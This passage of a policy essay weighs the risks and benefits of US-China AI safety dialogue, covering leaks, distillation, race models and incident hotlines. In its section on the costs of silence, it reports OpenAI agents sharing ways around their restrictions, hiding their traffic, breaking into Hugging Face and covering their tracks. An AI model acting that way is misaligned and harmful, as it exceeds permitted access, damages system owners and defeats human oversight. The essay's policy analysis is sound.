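Bucknall and colleagues look at joint research, which would go further than conversation. They ask whether it would advance the world's most capable AI, help a rival catch up, expose other strategic secrets (such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure) or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They consider these risks in work on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations.

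Verification means checking a claim, such as a developer's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. The developer has already made the claim, so the check need not reveal much else, and it is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries similarly let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a partner who helped to build the checking system could hide a backdoor in it and then cheat.

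Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger of leaks from them, because they mostly record what both sides already know. The researchers worry more that a country will shape an international standard to its own advantage.

Infrastructure is harder to share safely, because equipment for safety research can usually be used for other research too. A rival could use shared computers to develop a dangerous system, or tamper with shared software. Some infrastructure is much less sensitive, and Bucknall and colleagues give the example of *Inspect*, the British government's software for running tests on models.

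The greatest danger in evaluations is that testers will share tricks for getting the best performance out of a model. Testing for cyberattack skills may also require secret knowledge about cyberattacks, unlike testing for biased or false answers. Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation on verification and protocols less challenging than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't conclude that rivals should avoid the harder two.

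All of these ratings are expert judgments. Nobody measured how much a participant could learn from discussing red lines or evaluations. Researchers could try to measure this by staging a mock dialogue and asking analysts to estimate a laboratory's capabilities before and after reading the notes. The experts are also less independent of each other than a reader might assume from the number of papers. Saad Siddiqui, who led the work with Bucknall, also advised Guest and Williams, and Sören Mindermann, a co-author of Siddiqui and Bucknall's paper, was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus.

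The Singapore Consensus makes a more optimistic case for sharing than the others. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. The comparison seems right for something like a shared threshold for unacceptable risk, but it fits RLHF poorly, because RLHF made models better as well as safer. The text does make an exception for "areas of sensitive intellectual property".

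### What a cautious agenda costs

Guest and Williams acknowledge a weakness in their reply. They say several of their lower-risk discussions might be more productive if participants could draw on non-public information, such as observations from experiments with unreleased systems. A developer may be the only one to have noticed a new way for a model to misbehave. A warning from that developer could be more useful than a discussion of published papers, but it would also reveal something about the model. Guest and Williams deliberately leave open how much usefulness a government should give up for secrecy.

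The trade-off is greatest for the subjects people most want to discuss. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats came near the top of Kimmel's survey, but tests of models' abilities in these areas are among those Guest and Williams would rather not share. Bessent's November offer to share methods for testing models before release raises the same problem.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at Carnegie and another of Bucknall's co-authors, proposes that official talks begin with testing for extreme risks. The two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, but they would not discuss how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or share specialist knowledge in fields like biology. He adds that Shanghai AI Lab already runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results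 similar to Anthropic's. If so, Chinese researchers have less to learn from an American explanation of testing than the hawks might fear. Singer's limits could still be hard to keep in practice, because much of what a red team knows is which prompts work.

Some supporters of diplomacy want governments to reveal more on purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends that the United States and China exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities. Under Guest and Williams's definition, this would not be unintended disclosure because the governments would have chosen it. A hawk may think the choice unwise, but better discipline among the delegates would not settle that policy disagreement.

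An agenda also can't control what people say at dinner, where the choice and preparation of delegates matter more. Singer wants the American government to work closely with AI companies so that officials do not reveal intellectual property by accident. If that means including company researchers in the talks, people who know the secrets will be speaking directly with their Chinese counterparts. The same would be true of an idea Washington floated in September, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information. The companies could instead tell officials beforehand which subjects to avoid, without explaining why, but those officials could not answer a good follow-up question about what went wrong in an unreleased model.

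## Would the United States lose more than it gains?

Even careful delegates will probably let something slip. How much that matters depends on what the Americans learn in return, how easily China could have found the same thing elsewhere, and what might go wrong if the two countries did not talk.

### What Washington learns

Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, so she knows the risks of technology reaching China. At a July 2026 event that Chow reported on, she said talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". The second remark is awkward for supporters of dialogue, because a Chinese official who read it would have good reason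 to say less.

People who attend unofficial talks describe a milder kind of learning. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in several Track II exchanges writes that the Chinese side mostly wanted to discuss chip restrictions, the registration of models, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control. Over time, the participant writes, each side got a clearer sense of the other's concerns and practical constraints. Brookings' *From Geneva*, which draws on R. David Edelman's seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, also stresses the importance of sustained dialogue. Both participants kept going back, so they are likely to think the meetings worthwhile.

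A hawk can argue that the United States has more to lose from an exchange because it is ahead. Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, said in April 2026 that China was trying to steal AI models "because it is behind us". His statement, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), concerns theft and does not mention dialogue, but the same reasoning applies. The hawk could add that nearly all of China's models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so Americans can download them and measure what they do without asking anyone.

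The United States can download a Chinese model, but it can't learn from the model whether Beijing would let a company publish a more dangerous one, or whom to call after an accident. Talks are mainly useful for learning about intentions and procedures, which Washington finds harder to observe. So even if the United States knows more about AI than China does, it could still gain more from talks, provided its delegates kept to these subjects.

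Many Chinese analysts suspect that the dialogue favors the United States. According to Geopolitechs, they think Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. Some also worry that joint testing would be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, and they would refuse any inspection that required access to weights or training data. McGuire gives them some grounds for the first suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that place "some constraints on China's development of AI", though he would accept modest limits on American AI too.

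If each side gives away facts about its own systems, at most one can end up worse off relative to the other, so American and Chinese fears of losing more than the other side can't both be correct. Both fears could still harm the talks, because delegates who expect the other side to spy on them will stick to prepared statements.

### How else China gets American technology

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material covered the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the thefts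 as benefiting the People's Republic of China.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company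 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Even an inept thief took far more information than any delegate could pass on in conversation. The case is good evidence for the hawks' complaint about security at American companies. It is weaker evidence of a campaign directed from Beijing, and it has no bearing on what people say at safety talks.

Distillation works on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. A person asking one question a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 91 years to ask that many. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half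 its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The White House followed on 23 April with a memo from Michael Kratsios, its chief technology adviser. The memo referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read the memo as the start of a new round of technology controls. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers said the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to Moonshot's own innovations. By November Chinese developers were distilling more widely, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown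 Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026).

Most of the figures come from the companies that say they are victims, and one of them, Anthropic, also campaigns for export controls. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which calls for sanctions on the Chinese companies, concedes that the public record does not yet show how much any one of them relies on distillation.

Chinese companies can learn from American ones without deception, by reading American papers and hiring people who have worked at American companies. In early 2025, for example, Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Like a talkative delegate, a recruit brings only what he remembers, but his new colleagues can question him every day for years.

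These channels weaken, but do not refute, the claim that talks would give China something it could not get elsewhere. Distillation works only on released models and does not show how the developer trained them, whereas a conversation could reveal information about unreleased models or training methods. Hawks who worry about talks should therefore worry most about unreleased systems.

None of the hawks' main texts names a case in which an AI safety dialogue leaked a secret. This is only weak evidence against frequent, serious leaks. McGuire, for one, would have every reason to mention them, but they would be hard to detect. Ding left a trail of files and the distillers left account records, while a delegate who hears a useful hint over dinner leaves nothing for an investigator to find. The governments have also held very few talks in which a leak could have occurred.

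### How far ahead is the United States?

In the spring of 2026, most estimates put Chinese AI six months to a year behind American AI. Geopolitechs collects several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Chinese systems might be six to twelve months behind Mythos. The American government's AI testing centre reportedly placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about seven months.

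Test scores make the gap look smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the best American model scored 79.2% and the best Chinese one 78.8%. On LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers, the American lead was 27.7 points, which in the site's scoring system means people would prefer the American answer about 54% of the time. On expert-level tasks, the lead was 46.3 points, or a preference rate of about 57%. These gaps may be small partly because the tests no longer separate strong models well.

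All these estimates also leave out work that American laboratories have kept secret. The laboratories' internal lead may be longer than their lead in released products, and a careless delegate could reveal that secret work.

A lead measured in months fits Aschenbrenner's forecast that the key American secrets would leak by mid-2026. It fits equally well with Chinese researchers finding the methods on their own, or with distillation accounting for much of their progress. Somebody would have to trace how a particular Chinese company got a particular method to choose between these explanations. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would require the government to investigate such questions about distillation, but not about talks.

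The effect of losing computing power is a useful comparison for judging how much a leak from dialogue would matter. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to data centres abroad. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the effect of anything said at a safety dialogue.

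### Does disclosure make a race more dangerous?

A leak could do harm even if China never used it to build anything. If two developers learn how close they are, each may cut corners on safety to finish first. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of this problem.

The older one is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, each developer has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down. The developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that developer's safety level. Enmity sets how much each developer minds a rival's success. At full enmity, a developer considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

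Suppose two developers are at full enmity and both know that one is 0.3 ahead in capability. The one behind will give up all its precautions if that lets it win, so the leader can have a safety level of at most 0.3 without losing. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

Now suppose each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If each developer knows only its own capability, its best choice turns out to be a safety level of half that capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3:

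Each knows only its own capability: chance of disaster = 1 − 2/3 ≈ 33%

Each knows both capabilities: chance of disaster = average of (1 − lead), or zero if the lead exceeds 1 = 5/12 ≈ 42%

Disclosure raises the danger here because it makes developers very reckless in close races, while a developer with a large lead can at most be completely safe. The size of the effect depends on how much capability matters relative to corner-cutting. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the danger averages 67% with or without disclosure.

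In this model, the developer with the higher score wins the race, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, relaxes that assumption by including decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of finishing first. To use invented figures, a developer that is slightly ahead might have a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is low and a 99% chance when it is high. The researchers find that disclosure makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is high.

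Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months' lead could decide a war is about how much the winner gains. How decisive the race is depends instead on how reliably a small lead lasts. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese and American models have traded places at the top of some rankings since 2025, which suggests that small leads often don't last. But a race to build a system that could improve itself might be much more decisive than a race for the top of a leaderboard.

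Guest and Williams also point out that both models treat each developer as a single actor that maximises its expected payoff. People may not behave like that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on how dangerous those choices were or on their own attitudes to risk. If officials react the same way, news of a large American lead could make Beijing more reckless. That is a problem for McGuire, who wants American superiority to frighten China into accepting limits.

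The kind of information matters too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states. In the model, confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational in more cases. An American who revealed strong evidence that superintelligence was near might therefore make a pause harder to agree on. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that, when the risk is high enough, would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot observe each other well, each holds out, hoping the other will give up first. Those firms would benefit from knowing whether a rival had paused, and a government could confirm its own pause without describing its best AI model.

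### What silence would cost

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own) took over a disused German software wiki and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions and notes on hiding their internet traffic. Later, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and covered their tracks. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) stresses that neither incident involved a Chinese model or engineer. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says that a Chinese model helped with the clean-up at Hugging Face.

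If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have seen American software attack the bank and then hide the evidence. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may have too little time to tell such a failure from a deliberate attack, and might retaliate. She proposes emergency contact points as a first step. A call from Washington would reveal little in this case, because Beijing would already have seen what the agents did, though a warning about an incident China had not noticed would reveal more.

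Bessent kept chip controls out of the discussion when he proposed the alert system, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration accuses Chinese companies of stealing on an industrial scale, yet it evidently judged some disclosure worthwhile.

Misuse by third parties gives Washington another reason to talk. If Amodei was right about the gap, a Chinese company could have a model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws by the spring of 2027. If it then published the weights, as Chinese companies usually do, criminals anywhere could remove the safeguards and use the model against American hospitals or banks. American secrecy doesn't protect against that. Persuading Chinese developers to test for such abilities before release might help, although it could mean revealing something about how to test.

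The United States has faced this kind of choice before, with permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. Washington gave up very little, because the idea was simple enough to explain in a speech and did nothing to make a Soviet bomb more powerful. It stood to gain a lot if the Soviets adopted the locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

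Pakistan was a harder case. In 2007 The New York Times reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but had withheld the locks. By then engineers built them deep into the warhead, so explaining one could reveal how American warheads worked. Pakistani officials suspected that any American device would contain a hidden off switch. Chinese experts are similarly suspicious of joint testing of their models.

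The two cases suggest that sharing a safety idea benefits the United States when a rival's accident would hurt the United States and the rival can use the idea without learning the technology around it. Advice to test a model for cyberattack skills before publishing its weights meets this standard fairly easily, but a new training method with RLHF's side benefits does not. AI has fewer clear-cut cases than nuclear weapons do, because a lock on a weapon has no such side benefits.

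### Brookings's reply to McGuire

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, object that McGuire treats the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. In the technical exchanges they propose, neither side would make its actions conditional on the other's. Their model is the two governments' 2024 promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. They think each government already considered this wise for its own reasons, so the two only had to negotiate the announcement.

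McGuire would probably answer that an exchange without conditions benefits the side with less to teach. If the Americans explain their methods and the Chinese explain their regulations, Beijing gains technical knowledge without accepting any limits in return. He could cite his account of Geneva in support.

His plan looks less likely to leak insight than MacCarthy and Schonander's, because the whole purpose of the meetings they propose is to discuss technical content. Their agenda includes testing protocols, red teaming, alignment (getting a model to do what its users intend) and techniques for keeping models under control. Their best reply is that the United States benefits whenever a Chinese model becomes harder for terrorists to misuse, even if China offers nothing in return. That argument works well for testing and for securing open models, but less well for alignment, where RAND's worry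 about the Chinese army applies.
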